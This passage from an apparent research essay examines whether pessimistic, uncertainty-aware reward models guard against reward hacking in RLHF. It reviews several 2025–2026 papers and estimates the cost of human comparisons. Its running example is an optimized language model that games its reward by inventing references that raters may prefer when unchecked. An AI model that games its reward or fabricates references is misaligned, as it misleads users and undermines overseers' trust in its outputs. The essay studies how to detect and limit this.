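Researchers continue to add uncertainty penalties to language-model training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) obtains the uncertainty from ensembles or by prompting a language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, worst-case and variance rules from one formula, if the reward model outputs a probability distribution instead of a single score. The formula gives a way to use the distribution, but for a property that never varied in the training data, the distribution's width still has to come from a prior.

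RewardUQ compared common methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models and found that the size and initialization of the base model affected the results most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose pretrained models and, according to RewardUQ, would have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. One of RewardUQ's ensembles uses a penalty, similar to one Osband and colleagues tried, that pulls each member's weights towards their random starting values. Unlike weight decay, this penalty preserves the members' disagreement about a feature that was zero in every training answer. The initialization still determines the size of that disagreement, and RewardUQ's measures of accuracy and calibration can assess it only if the feature varies in the evaluation comparisons.

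*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) fits an uncertainty penalty only to school maths problems, then uses it to choose answers to harder maths problems and to a general reasoning benchmark. This is a more demanding test than using held-out school maths problems. But many properties of the answers change at once between these benchmarks, so the test can't isolate a property that never varied in the training data.

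The theoretical work has the same limit as the theorem for offline agents. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a language model on the lowest reward estimate from an ensemble whose members use different subsets of the comparisons. Any property missing from the full dataset is also missing from every subset. In the 2023 analysis of pairwise comparisons, by contrast, pessimism solves a problem of sparse data. A feature with a true weight of −1 appears in only one comparison, which has a 27% chance of going the wrong way. If it does, ordinary fitting gives the feature a positive weight and picks a bad action. The error of the pessimistic method approaches zero.

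*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed preference data increased reward hacking when the models later trained online. Its reward and its uncertainty estimate both came from the same ensemble of three models. Overall, there is good evidence that pessimistic reward models protect against noisy labels and rare answers, but much weaker evidence that they help with properties that the comparisons never varied.

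### Comparing the optimized model's own answers

Developers can get the missing evidence by asking people to compare answers from the optimized model. If the model has begun to make up references, developers can learn from these comparisons how much people mind. If a share p of the answers has some property, two randomly chosen answers differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 15% at p = 8% and 50% at p = 50%. But if every answer has the property, no pair differs in it, and the new comparisons are as uninformative about it as the old ones. Developers should then pair the optimized model's answers with answers from an earlier version.

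Suppose a reward model's weight on made-up references has a prior standard deviation of 1, and raters compare answers that differ only in this respect. If the true weight is near zero, 100 comparisons reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the same reduction takes about 400 comparisons. At five minutes each, which is not much time for checking references, 400 comparisons take 33 hours. Real answers usually differ in several ways at once, so raters would need more pairs to separate the effects.

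RewardUQ describes high-quality human preference data as expensive, and Coste and colleagues used a model instead of people for that reason. They also cite agreement between human raters of only 60–75%. People can't rate everything an optimizer considers, either. The largest best-of-n test generated 12.5 million answers, which took about 700 hours to produce and score on a high-end graphics processor.

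Choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty might reduce the cost, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 and found it no better than random choice. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members came from the same language model. Comparing answers that the optimized model writes doesn't require that uncertainty to be accurate.

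One round of comparisons may not be enough, because further training can lead the language model to produce answers with another property that raters haven't compared. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would still help as much if developers regularly retrained the reward model on new human comparisons. If raters don't check the references, they may prefer answers with convincing fake ones. The data would then include variation in this property, but the labels would teach the reward model to favor fake references.
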